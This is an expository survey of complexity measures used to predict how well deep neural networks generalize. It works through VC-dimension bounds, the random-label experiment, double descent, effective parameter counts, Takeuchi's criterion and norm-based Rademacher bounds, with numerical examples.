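# Complexity measures for predicting how well deep neural networks generalize: norms, margins, parameter counts and pruned size

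## The generalization gap and what a complexity measure is

A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained neural network, and usually its training data, to indicate how much worse the network will do on new data than on the training data. Some measures count the network's weights. Others add or multiply the sizes of its weight matrices, compare the scores it gives to right and wrong answers, or measure how much it shrinks when pruned.

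A network that classifies images gives each image a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which may number in the millions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, nearly always by some version of stochastic gradient descent, until the network classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly. The training error is the share of those examples that the trained network misclassifies. Its error on new examples from the same source matters more, but nobody can compute that exactly because it is an average over an unknown distribution. The usual estimate is the test error, the share of examples not used in training that the network misclassifies. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the training error. If a network misclassifies 500 of 50,000 training images and 800 of 10,000 test images, its training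 error is 1%, its test error is 8%, and its generalization gap is about 7 percentage points.

Definitions of the gap vary. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, take the absolute value of the difference, while Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, measure it in loss, the smooth penalty that training minimizes, rather than in mistakes. Under any of these definitions, a small gap doesn't show that a network is good. A network that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and new data, so its gap is about zero. At interpolation, where the network classifies every training example correctly, the gap in error equals the error on new data, so a small gap does mean few mistakes on new data.

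### What a measure may use, and why anyone wants one

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares 40 measures on thousands of networks. It states the usual rule that a measure may depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on a validation set. A measure can therefore use the final weights, the initial weights (and so the distance between the two), the scores on the training examples, and the training history, such as the number of steps taken to reach a given loss. Allowing held-out data would make the task trivial, since the best measure would always be test error minus training error.

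But held-out data are often easy to get, and they give a good estimate of the true error. For a single classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, the starting point of *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021), implies that the true error exceeds the error on n fresh examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, that is 1.2 percentage points. Theorems that use only the training data have trouble matching this. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes even the best PAC-Bayes bounds, one leading type, as significantly weaker for neural networks than the estimate from an ordinary train/test split.

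So the wish for a guarantee is a rather weak reason to want a complexity measure, unless examples are so scarce that none can be spared from training. *Flatness After All?* (2025) took up something like that case, with small networks and training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 images. It set measures based on the training data alone against cross-validation, which means retraining several times with a different slice of the data held back each time. One measure, an effective rank of a matrix describing the curvature of the loss, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with the gap. (Kendall's tau scores the agreement of two rankings, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical.)

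The better reason for wanting a complexity measure is that it could explain why a network generalizes, whereas a test set can only show that it does. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) set out three requirements for such a measure in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. It should be much lower for a network trained on correct labels than for one trained on random labels. It should fall when extra hidden units reduce the test error. Among networks that reach zero training error by different training methods, it should be lower for those that generalize better.

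Cheng and colleagues point out that a measure that works well as a training penalty doesn't necessarily predict generalization. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, often improves test performance, but this doesn't imply that, across many trained networks, the ones with smaller weights generalize better.

### Bounds and predictors

A complexity measure can do two jobs. As part of a generalization bound, it yields an upper limit on the error that holds with high probability. As a predictor it only has to put networks in the right order, so that the one with the higher value has the larger gap. No theorem is needed for that, and success at one job is compatible with complete failure at the other. Take three invented networks, each with zero training error, and two invented bounds on their error:

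| Network | True error | Bound 1 | Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 300% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 500% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 900% | 20% |

Bound 1 is vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 100% and a limit of 300% rules nothing out, yet it ranks the networks perfectly. Bound 2 is valid and informative for all three, but picking the network with the lowest value would select C, the worst. Ranking depends only on the order of the values, so, as Neyshabur and colleagues observe, any increasing transformation of a measure is an equivalent notion of complexity. For example, multiplying Bound 1 by a thousand would not change how it ranks the networks.

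Researchers disagree about which job matters for explanation. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) hold that an explanation logically requires a nonvacuous bound. A theorem that permits an error of 300% doesn't establish that a low value of the measure keeps the error down, so the correlation may have another cause. Jiang and colleagues accept that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current tasks, conclude that the proofs are no evidence of a causal link, and use controlled correlations instead. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) go further and treat even proven bounds for modern networks as diagnostics. They also worry that optimizing a bound for tightness may sacrifice qualitative insight. Dziugaite and Roy seem right that a vacuous theorem leaves the causal question open. But tightness alone can't be enough,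 because Bound 2 is nonvacuous and would explain nothing about why A beats C.

### Uniform convergence

Hoeffding's bound for a single classifier applies only to a classifier fixed before the data are drawn. It does not apply to a trained classifier's error on its training set, because training chose the classifier for its performance on those data. With enough candidates, some will fit the sample by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a single bound on the gap that holds for every classifier in a class at once, and therefore for whichever one training selects.

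Alquier derives the simplest case. For one classifier, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than s is at most e^(−2ns²), where n is the number of training examples. For M classifiers, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M·e^(−2ns²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for s gives a limit on the gap of √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.55 percentage points for one classifier and 1.0 for a thousand, so choosing among a thousand classifiers raises it only slightly. But a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings, and the same formula then gives a limit of about 1,900 percentage points.

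For infinite classes, theorists replace the count M with a capacity, a measure of how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) summarizes the central theorem, which states that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

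A defender of this approach could reply to the figure of 1,900 that stochastic gradient descent may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the class, which would make the class's effective capacity modest even though its nominal capacity is huge.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that reply in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". This left no relationship between images and labels for a network to learn. They then trained standard networks without changing the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training such as learning rate and batch size.

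A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights and no explicit regularization, classified 100% of the training images correctly whether the labels were true or random. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing would achieve. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 percentage points to 90, though the architecture, its size and the optimizer were unchanged. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise.

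An upper bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture and the training algorithm has the same value in both runs. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points on the true labels. Considering only the functions that training reaches does not help, because training also reached a perfect fit to the random labels. The size of the function class, nominal or effective, therefore cannot explain the good test results by itself.

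Researchers still dispute how much else the experiment overturned. According to a 2026 Alignment Forum post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, it ended the optimism of the time but ruled out only measures that depend solely on the class and on properties of the algorithm that don't involve the data. A norm or margin computed from the trained weights can differ between the two runs, so it remains a candidate. In their 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues use the experiment to set a minimum test for measures of generalization: a good one cannot have the same value on natural and randomized data. Some theorists have since argued that uniform convergence, in any form, may be unable to explain deep learning.

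Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that generalization never needed rethinking. He points to an old bound in which each classifier h receives a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights summing to at most one. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a classifier with a high prior weight gets a tight bound even if the class as a whole can fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this general kind, arguing that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity to generalization, since what counts as simple depends on the encoding. The two points are compatible because the bound Wilson cites applies to individual classifiers but holds for any prior fixed in advance. It does not explain why the networks that training finds should have high weight.

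### Layers, norms and margins

Most of the remaining candidate measures are defined in terms of the network's internals. A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix. Between layers, most modern networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A three-layer network of this kind computes W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x)), where φ is the ReLU and x is the input.

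Two norms measure the size of a weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), it is √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, the transpose of W times W. Here WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is √45, or about 6.71. W stretches the vector (1, 1) by this factor, since it maps that vector, of length √2, to (3, 9), of length √90. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and it is much smaller when a matrix stretches many directions about equally.

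The output margin of an example is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If a picture of a cat gets 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", its margin is 3. A negative margin means the network misclassified the example. To summarize a training set, researchers usually take a low percentile of the margins, since the minimum depends on a single odd example. Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile, and Neyshabur and colleagues use the 5th.

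Norms and margins both depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling the last weight matrix doubles every margin without changing any of the network's decisions. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 changes the Frobenius norm of each layer tenfold but leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Sharpness describes how quickly perturbing the weights raises the training loss, and a network with low sharpness sits in a flat region of the loss. One common version is the largest increase in loss when each weight w can move by at most α(|w| + 1), for some small α. Another is the average increase over random perturbations. The intuition is that a flat solution needs less precision to describe and so captures less accidental detail. But rescaling the layers can change sharpness without changing the function. Also, when Neyshabur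 and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels, their smaller networks were less sharp on the random labels, the opposite of what the intuition predicts.

PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over weights. They apply to a randomized classifier, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. A second distribution P, the prior, is fixed before seeing the data. The bound grows with the divergence of Q from P, which takes the place of ln M. If P is a Gaussian centred at zero and Q is a Gaussian with the same variance σ² centred at the trained weights w, Neyshabur and colleagues bound the expected error by the training error, plus the average sharpness under noise of size σ, plus 4√((‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ))/m), where m is the number of training examples and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.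 More noise shrinks the last term but raises the sharpness, so the bound is useful only if the network tolerates a lot of noise. Dziugaite and Roy searched for the best Q by gradient descent and obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22%, while the error measured on held-out data was about 3%.

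## Counting parameters: VC dimension and effective numbers of parameters

The simplest complexity measure is the number of weights in the network. Its theoretical support comes from VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for the corners of a triangle, but for no set of four points in the plane. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, which is also the number of parameters in a line's equation (two weights and an offset).

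A model class's VC dimension can differ from its parameter count. A classifier that labels x by the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but the class of such classifiers has infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can fit any labeling of suitably chosen points. Conversely, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, mention a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters, so adding parameters does not make it more flexible.

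### From VC dimension to a bound

For a finite class of M classifiers and n training examples, the limit on the gap was √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). In an infinite class, many classifiers label the sample identically, so the number of distinct labelings the class can produce on n examples can replace M. This number can be as high as 2^n when n is no larger than the VC dimension V. For larger n, a classical lemma caps it at (en/V)^V, which grows only as a power of n. The term ln M then becomes V·ln(en/V), and the limit on the gap shrinks as √(V/n), up to a logarithmic factor that sharper proofs remove, so halving the limit takes about four times as many examples. The full argument also compares the training set with a second, imaginary one, which changes the constants.

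Jiang and colleagues give a version with explicit constants for two-class problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most 144√(V/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

Applying this to a network requires knowing its VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks. With W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times W·L·log W, and some networks of that size reach a constant times W·L·log(W/L). The two bounds differ only by a constant factor unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of weights, which doesn't happen in practice. Earlier upper bounds had terms in W² or W·L².

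The lower bound shows why depth multiplies the parameter count. A network can reproduce any table of zeros and ones by storing each column as the binary digits of a single weight. Its first layer selects the weight for the requested column, and the later layers extract the digit for the requested row. More layers can extract more digits, so each weight can encode more labels. This is a worst case, since it depends on weights with many exact digits, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs would produce them. Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound counts weights near the input more heavily than weights near the output.

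For a network with one million weights and 50,000 training images, the bound is vacuous even if we ignore constants and assume that the VC dimension V is equal to the number of weights W. Then √(V/n) is √20, or about 4.5, which is a limit of 450 percentage points. With ten layers, W·L·log₂W is about 200 million, so the square root is about 63, and multiplying by the factor of 144 gives about 9,000. Even with V = W and no constants, a limit of 10 percentage points would require 100 million images.

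### The count as a measure

Jiang and colleagues turned both the count and the VC bound into measures for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. If layer i has filters k_i pixels wide, c_{i−1} input channels and c_i output channels, their parameter count is

P = Σ k_i² · c_{i−1} · (c_i + 1), summed over the layers.

A layer with 3×3 filters and 96 channels in and out contributes 9 × 96 × 97 = 83,808. Their VC measure, for a network with d layers that sorts images r pixels wide into κ classes, is

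μ_VC = (4000κ·√(d · log₂(6dr)³ · P) + √(log(1/δ)))².

The corresponding limit on the gap is √(μ_VC/n). For a million parameters, ten layers, ten classes, 32-pixel images and 50,000 examples, it comes to about 20 million. Part of the excess comes from the proof. Jiang and colleagues rewrite max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, as a stack of ReLU layers, and this inflates the depth. They also treat a ten-class problem as a set of two-class problems, one for each pair of classes, which introduces the factor κ. They suspect that some of these dependencies are artifacts, so they also test P by itself.

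A vacuous bound can still rank networks correctly, so the parameter count is worth testing separately as a predictor of generalization. Neither P nor μ_VC changes with the learning rate or the length of training, so neither can distinguish networks that differ only in those respects. Both also fail the random-label test.

Where the count does vary, it tends to be higher for networks that generalize better, the opposite of what a complexity measure should show. Jiang and colleagues cite practitioners' common experience that deeper and wider networks have smaller generalization gaps, and in their own comparison the count correlates negatively with the gap. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) trained residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, on CIFAR-10. As they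 widened the networks, the parameter count rose and the test error fell.

### Double descent

Textbooks long described test error as a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the point where the model fits the training data exactly. Test error falls, rises to a peak near that point, and then falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent, though *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989.

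Their clearest example uses random features, equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen, so that training sets only the output weights. On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, the smallest number that allows an exact fit to the training data, and the model was useless as a classifier at that point. With more features, its accuracy rose past the best value from the classical part of the curve.

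Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the norm of the solution. With more features than examples, infinitely many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, and they choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. A larger class contains more exact fits, including smoother ones. In a one-dimensional example with 10 data points, the norm of the output weights (scaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

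A two-layer network with all its weights trained showed a similar curve on 4,000 digits. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples times the number of classes. Belkin and colleagues infer that ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, may need a billion parameters for an exact fit, and that most networks trained on it would then be on the classical side of the peak. That extrapolation looks doubtful, because the larger Inception network in the random-label experiment matched 95% of random ImageNet labels with only about 25 million weights. Multiplying by the number of classes makes sense for squared loss, which is zero only when every class score equals its target, but a network classifies an image correctly whenever the right class gets the highest score.

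Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that the pattern also occurs in modern architectures, including ResNets and transformers. Maddox and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With clean labels, the test loss showed a double descent as width increased, but the test error did not. To see double descent in the test error, they corrupted 20% of the labels, as Nakkiran and colleagues had done.

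These results rule out the raw parameter count as a general predictor, but they don't contradict the VC bound, which only sets an upper limit. The gap grows with the count up to the peak, then shrinks as the count rises further along the second descent, where the training error is zero. No increasing function of the count can match both trends. Whether the count looks like a good predictor depends on which side of the peak the tested networks lie on.

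### Effective parameters in classical models

One reply is that the raw number of parameters is the wrong number to use. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) use this argument to defend the old U-shaped curve for the models outside deep learning that Belkin and colleagues had studied (decision trees, boosting and linear regression).

Decision trees illustrate the argument. A tree sorts examples into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf, so a single tree cannot usefully have more leaves than training examples. To add parameters beyond that limit, Belkin and colleagues averaged several full-grown trees. The horizontal axis of their plot therefore counts leaves up to the peak in test error and trees after it. When Curth and colleagues increased only the number of leaves, test error followed the usual U shape or an L shape. It fell and levelled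 off when they increased only the number of trees. Switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees moved or removed the peak.

Curth and colleagues prove that when a linear regression has more features than its n examples, the smallest-norm solution is identical to an ordinary regression on exactly n features, built from the main directions of variation in the inputs. Adding raw features therefore increases the number of fitted parameters only up to n. Beyond that, it only improves the n features that the regression uses.

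To put all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σ s_i(x)·y_i. For any set of m inputs x_1, …, x_m, they define the effective number of parameters as

p = (n/m) · Σ_j Σ_i s_i(x_j)².

The sum of squared weights measures how much label noise passes into a prediction. If a model averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, each label has weight 1/k, so the squared weights add up to 1/k and the effective number of parameters, p, is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, p is 10,000 if the model copies the nearest label and 1,000 if it averages the nearest ten. For ordinary linear regression with fewer features than examples, p at the training inputs equals the number of features.

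The value of p depends on the inputs at which it is measured. In the linear regression with more features than examples, the model's prediction for each training example is that example's own label, so p measured at the training inputs stays fixed at n. Measured at test inputs, p falls as raw features are added, and it also falls as trees are added to a forest. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p measured at test inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

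This resolves the paradox for the classical models, but the effective parameter count has limits as a complexity measure. Calculating it requires test inputs, though not their labels. Two forests with the same effective count can also have different errors, because adding trees shifts the whole U-curve down as well as to the left. Curth and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the argument extends to deep networks.

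### Effective dimensionality

Maddox and colleagues propose a count that does apply to deep networks. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue λ_i of the Hessian gives the curvature of the loss along one direction in the space of weights. The effective dimensionality is

N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + z),

where z is a positive constant. A direction whose curvature is far above z adds almost 1, and a direction whose curvature is far below z adds almost nothing. With z = 1 and eigenvalues 99, 9, 1, 0.01 and 0, the terms are 0.99, 0.9, 0.5, 0.01 and 0, so a model with five weights has an effective dimensionality of 2.4.

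The effective number of parameters is an idea from Bayesian statistics, which David MacKay used in 1992 to count the directions in which the data determine the weights. If moving the weights in some direction barely changes the loss, the data have not determined them in that direction. Maddox and colleagues checked this on a network with 2,181 parameters trained on 1,000 points in the plane. They moved the weights by half the length of the weight vector along a combination of the 500 flattest directions, without changing the label the network gave any point. A shift one hundredth as large along the three most curved directions changed the decision boundary substantially.

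In their ResNet experiment on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality fell along with test loss once the networks were wide enough to bring training loss close to zero. Among convolutional networks with equal parameter counts, effective dimensionality and test loss were both higher in wide, shallow networks than in deeper ones.

The measure follows test loss only among networks with near-zero training loss. Like sharpness, it is sensitive to rescaling of the layers, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterization. For the ResNets, they computed 100 eigenvalues. Each positive eigenvalue adds less than 1, so the estimate could not exceed 100, however many directions the data had determined. They argue that the omitted eigenvalues are mostly close to zero.

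Maddox and colleagues report that effective dimensionality also mirrors double descent in linear regression, using a model fitted to 200 data points. Curth and colleagues object that it does not decrease once there are more features than examples, and therefore cannot explain the second descent. The algebra supports the objection. For squared loss the Hessian is, up to a constant, ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the table of features, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of ΦΦᵀ. A new feature adds a term to ΦΦᵀ that can't lower any eigenvalue, so N_eff can't fall for a fixed z. It could fall only if something were rescaled as the model grew. In a deep network the Hessian also depends on the weights that training finds, so N_eff can fall there, but the linear case doesn't explain why.

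### Takeuchi's information criterion

Effective dimensionality considers only the curvature of the loss. A criterion that Kei Takeuchi published in 1976 also considers how much the gradient of the loss varies from one example to the next. In classical statistics, parameters fitted to n examples land a little way from the best possible ones. This opens the gap in loss from both sides. The fitted parameters do better on the training data than the best ones would, and they do worse on new data. Each effect has an expected size of about Tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n), so the expected gap in loss is

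Tr(H⁻¹C) / n.

H is the Hessian of the expected loss, C is the average outer product of the gradient with itself over examples, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both matrices are diagonal, a direction with curvature 10 and gradient variance 1 adds 0.1 to the trace, while a direction with curvature 0.5 and gradient variance 2 adds 4. By this measure, a flat direction can hurt generalization more than a sharp one.

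When the model can represent the true distribution exactly, H equals C and the trace is the number of weights, d. The formula then reduces to the older Akaike information criterion, which predicts a gap of d/n. For a million weights and 50,000 images, that gap would be 20, although guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. So any success of the general formula in large networks has to come from the difference between H and C.

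Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the criterion on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures and four datasets, combined into 15 settings. The largest architecture, VGG-16, has about 134 million weights. Exact computation is infeasible even for a small ResNet, which would need over 200 terabytes of memory, so they relied mainly on approximations that take less computation. One is the ratio Tr(C)/Tr(F), where F is the Fisher information matrix, which they substitute for H. The table gives the rank correlation of that ratio with the gap in loss for some of the settings.

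| Network | Dataset | Weights per training example | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Three-layer | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Six-layer | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.86 |

Naganuma and colleagues attribute the split to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In a sufficiently wide network, the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting point. The loss then has a single best solution, and the classical derivation holds. The derivation fails outside this regime because many different weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. In the ten settings they consider close to the NTK regime, tau ranged from 0.47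 to 0.88. For the three-layer network, tau was still −0.43 with the full matrices, so the failure there was not due to using the ratio that takes less compute.

But they did not measure closeness to the regime directly. They used the number of weights per example as a proxy and acknowledge that a high ratio is not sufficient. The ratio also does not explain all of their results, since a three-layer linear network with shortcut connections had a tau of 0.80 with only 0.02 weights per example.

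Other features of the experiments make the high correlations less impressive than they look. Naganuma and colleagues estimated the trace on validation data, which complexity measures are not usually allowed to use. They also left out batch normalization and data augmentation, both standard in practice. For ResNet-8, they searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 10 with a fixed number of training steps, so some networks may have barely learned anything and would have had almost no generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues avoided this kind of design because the training loss alone can predict generalization well when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Each correlation also compares only networks of one architecture on one dataset. The raw parameter count is constant within such a group, so the results do not show that the criterion can correct the errors that come from using the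 raw count to compare networks of different widths and depths.

For networks outside the NTK regime, Naganuma and colleagues point to singular learning theory, which drops the assumption of a single best solution. In 2025, Edmund Lau and colleagues used it to define the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. If the volume shrinks like ε^λ, the coefficient is λ, and 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters. For the loss w₁² + w₂², these weight settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1 and the effective number of parameters is 2. For (w₁ + w₂)², where only the sum of the weights matters, they form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 and the effective number is 1.

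## Norms of the weights: layer products, path norm and distance from initialization

Norm-based measures use the size of a network's weights. Parameter count ignores size, so it is the same for two networks with the same architecture, whether their weights are close to zero or in the thousands. The idea behind norm-based measures comes from linear models, where a predictor with small weights generalizes well however many weights it has. It is harder to apply to deep networks because the effects of their layers multiply.

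### Why layer norms multiply

Take two inputs, x and x′. The first layer multiplies both by W₁, and the results differ by W₁(x − x′). By the definition of the spectral norm ‖W₁‖₂, the two results are at most ‖W₁‖₂·‖x − x′‖ apart. The ReLU cannot increase that distance, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The second layer then stretches the remaining difference by at most ‖W₂‖₂, and so on. After d layers,

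‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_d‖₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

A Lipschitz constant is a factor that limits how much a network can stretch the difference between two inputs. If three layers have spectral norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the network stretches differences by a factor of at most 9, so changing an image by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.9. The true limit may be much lower, because the product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

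In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant alone does not give a useful generalization bound. A small product of spectral norms means that a new image close to a training image gets similar scores and therefore the same label, but this guarantees generalization only if there are training images near every possible new image. The number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the number of examples required scales as the ratio of the product of spectral norms to the margin, raised to the power of the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so even a ratio of 2 gives 2 to the power of 3,072.

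### From linear predictors to deep networks

Most norm bounds limit the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the training inputs. To compute it, we give each input x_i a random sign ε_i, find the largest average of ε_i·f(x_i) over functions f in the class, and average this maximum over all draws of the signs. If the complexity is low, every function in the class has a small generalization gap.

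In the linear case, f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most M and every input x has length at most B.

1. The best w for a given set of signs points in the direction of the sum Σε_i x_i, so the maximum is (M/n)·‖Σε_i x_i‖, where n is the number of examples.
2. The random signs make most of the sum cancel, so its average length is at most B√n rather than Bn.
3. The complexity is therefore at most MB/√n.

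The limit does not depend on the number of weights. With M = 10, B = 1 and 50,000 examples, it is 0.045 whether there are a thousand dimensions or a billion.

Peter Bartlett argued in 1998 that the same principle holds for neural networks, and that the size of the weights matters more than their number. He limited the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the approach to a family of norms that includes the Frobenius norm. If layer i has a Frobenius norm of at most M_i, their limit on the complexity is, up to a constant,

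B · 2^d · M₁ · M₂ · … · M_d / √n.

The width of the layers no longer appears in the bound, but each layer now contributes a factor of 2, so ten layers give a factor of about 1,000. The 2s come from a proof that removes the layers one at a time. Removing a weight matrix contributes its norm, as in the linear case, and removing the ReLU below it contributes a 2.

Neyshabur and colleagues also show that limiting the sum of all the squared weights, which weight decay penalizes, leaves an exponential dependence on depth that no better proof can remove. An example helps show why. If the squared weights add up to 40 and the total is split equally between two layers, the product of their Frobenius norms is 20. If it is split equally among ten layers, each has a norm of 2 and the product is 1,024.

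With separate limits on each layer's norm, the factor of 2^d turned out to be avoidable. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed the layers from the exponential of the complexity rather than from the complexity itself, and took the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^d becomes d·ln 2, and tuning a free parameter reduces this to a square root. Their limit is

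B · (1 + √(2·ln 2·d)) · M₁ · M₂ · … · M_d / √n.

For ten layers, the factor in brackets is 4.7. The product of norms is still there and is usually the larger problem. Five layers, each with a Frobenius norm of 10, give a limit of about 1,600 for inputs of length 1 and 50,000 examples. The bound on the error divides this limit by the margin, so it would be vacuous unless the margins were in the thousands.

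Golowich and colleagues remove their bound's explicit dependence on depth under two conditions. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms must be at most a constant R, and the product of their spectral norms must be at least a constant Γ. The ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the matrix has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. Under the two conditions, these ratios multiply to at most R/Γ, so if the network has many layers, at least one must have a ratio close to 1. That layer passes on little more than a single number, so the layers after it compute roughly a function of one variable, which is simple however many layers there are.

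The resulting bound shrinks only as n^(-1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are quite restrictive in practice. If each of the d layers has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product of the norms alone is at least 2^d.

Spectral norms are an attractive replacement for Frobenius norms because they are smaller, but Golowich and colleagues prove that limiting them alone leaves a complexity that can grow as the square root of the width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) identifies a related limit for a weight matrix with Frobenius norm at most B, followed by any function with Lipschitz constant L. The number of examples needed for accuracy ε does not depend on the number of weights, but it grows exponentially in L²B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With a single weight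 vector in place of the matrix, it grows only in proportion to L²B²/ε². If LB/ε is 4, the two numbers are roughly 9 million and 16, ignoring constants. A proof that uses only the Lipschitz constant of the later layers will therefore give a very weak bound.

### Formulas for the measures

To rank networks, one can drop the constants and the sample size and keep the part that depends on the weights. Jiang and colleagues give formulas for the main candidate measures, listed here for a network with d layers, where W_i⁰ is the initial value of W_i and w is the vector of all the weights.

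| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Product of squared spectral norms | ∏ ‖W_i‖₂² |
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | ∏ ‖W_i‖_F² |
| Depth-normalized product (either norm) | d · (∏ ‖W_i‖²)^(1/d) |
| Sum of squared weights | Σ ‖W_i‖_F² |
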